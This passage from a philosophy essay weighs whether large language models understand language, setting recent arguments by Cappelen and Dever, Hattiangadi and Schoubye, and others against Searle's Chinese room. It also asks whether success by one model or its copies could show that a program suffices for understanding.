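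It can also be unclear what has passed a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine a language model with a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of the task. If such a system succeeds at a task that requires understanding, the understanding might belong to the model, or only to the model and harness together. The same question arises in the systems reply, about the man in the room and his ledger.

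### For and against understanding in language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They object to inferring that a machine has no mind from a low-level description of it, such as "it is just predicting the next word", and call this the "Just an X" fallacy. The same inference would show that people have no minds, since a brain can be described as just cells exchanging chemicals.

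Cappelen and Dever begin with plain observations, for example that a model answered a question or made a suggestion. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing it involves believing it, and so on for other mental states. Mistakes and invented facts don't defeat the argument, since people who understand also make mistakes. Cappelen and Dever describe their approach as evidential rather than functionalist, and they deliberately leave consciousness out. They take understanding to be whatever a system must have to do what we observe it doing.

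Much then depends on what "answer" means. The people outside Searle's room also call the operator's output "answers", and Searle would say that only those people take it that way. If answering requires understanding, he will deny that the model answers anything, but if it requires only printing a suitable sentence, a lookup table can do it. Cappelen and Dever need a sense of "answer" that requires more than printing a suitable sentence but less than understanding, and a reason to think that language models answer in that sense. The interpretability results supply part of that reason, though Cappelen and Dever don't want to start from low-level details.

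On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs lack literal meaning because such meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. They also reject the suggestion that a model's words could get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

The first premise is plausible in some cases. If the wind blew sand into the shape of the word "hamburger", the marks would arguably mean nothing. The second premise is disputed, because intentions are among the states that Cappelen and Dever attribute to the models. Researchers at Anthropic identified circuits that a model uses to plan the structure of a poem, so at least some of its words are planned. But planning a rhyme is different from intending a word to mean something, and nobody has isolated such an intention.

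Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is only about what the models produce. The argument needs a further premise to show that they understand nothing of what they receive, because a dog may understand "walk" without being able to say anything that has a literal meaning.

*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models*, a chapter published by Leiden University, takes a third approach. It asks when it is reasonable for people to think of a language model as understanding, given its behavior and its role in society, rather than whether the model in fact understands. This is a sensible question for someone who has to work with such a system, but answering it does not settle the question Searle asked. For example, it may be reasonable to think of a chess program as wanting to protect its queen, because that helps you beat it, even if the program has no wants.

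Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That fits the evidence here, since people who accept all the same experiments can still disagree about the verdict:

| What understanding requires | What would count as evidence | Where language models stand |
|---|---|---|
| A method that gives correct answers without limit (Choi's "knowing") | Success on problems too varied to memorise | Strong evidence for many subjects, none for an unlimited range |
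| A grasp of connections (Beckmann and Queloz) | Features and circuits that researchers can find and alter | Clear in small models, partial and mixed with shortcuts in large ones |
| Whatever answering a question involves (Cappelen and Dever) | Ordinary conversation | Met, if the models really do answer |
| Conscious experience (Searle's later view) | No agreed test | Unknown |

If understanding is an ability or a certain kind of internal organisation, I think it is now hard to deny that some computers understand some things. But if understanding requires consciousness, none of these experiments was designed to detect it.

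### From one machine to every machine

Even convincing evidence that one model, running in one data centre, understands Chinese would not establish that its program is sufficient for understanding, because the chips, the training or the contact with users might matter too.

(Failures are even less informative about the general claims. GPT-3.5's mistakes about a transparent bag didn't show that no program could get the question right, and later programs might get it right without understanding it.)

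Companies already run copies of the same model on many machines, and the copies behave alike. This doesn't show whether understanding goes with the program, because the program fixes both what a machine prints and the internal numbers that interpretability researchers study, apart from small rounding differences and deliberate randomness. A test that looks only at these will give the same result on every machine that runs the program, whether or not they all understand. Searle would expect identical transcripts too, and an operator in his room who worked through Claude's calculations by hand would write down the same high value for the Golden Gate Bridge.

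Repeating the test on other hardware is therefore informative only if we already have reason to think the test measures understanding. If understanding is defined by abilities, we have that reason, and one success nearly establishes lawful sufficiency, because anything that runs the program fast enough on the same inputs has the same abilities. On Searle's view we lack that reason, so successful copies would not be evidence of understanding, however many there were.

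Bodies are easier to vary in a way that could matter. Engineers can connect a model to cameras and arms, or limit it to text, and see which abilities remain. A model's history is harder to vary because every copy inherits its weights from the same training, and nobody will ever get those weights by chance. Comparing separately trained models helps somewhat. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found that several larger language models of different designs had formed strikingly similar internal representations of the Othello board. This suggests that training reliably produces such representations, but the models are different programs, so their similarity doesn't show what any one of them would guarantee without its training history.

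If the laws of nature allow anyone to keep Searle's room running, lawful sufficiency must hold for the room too. Someone who argues for lawful sufficiency from a model in a data centre must then accept that the room understands Chinese, even though it would take 440 years for each piece of a word. No experiment in the data centre can show that the room understands. That requires a theory of understanding on which speed and material make no difference. To establish program sufficiency, the theory must also imply that understanding consists in the computation.
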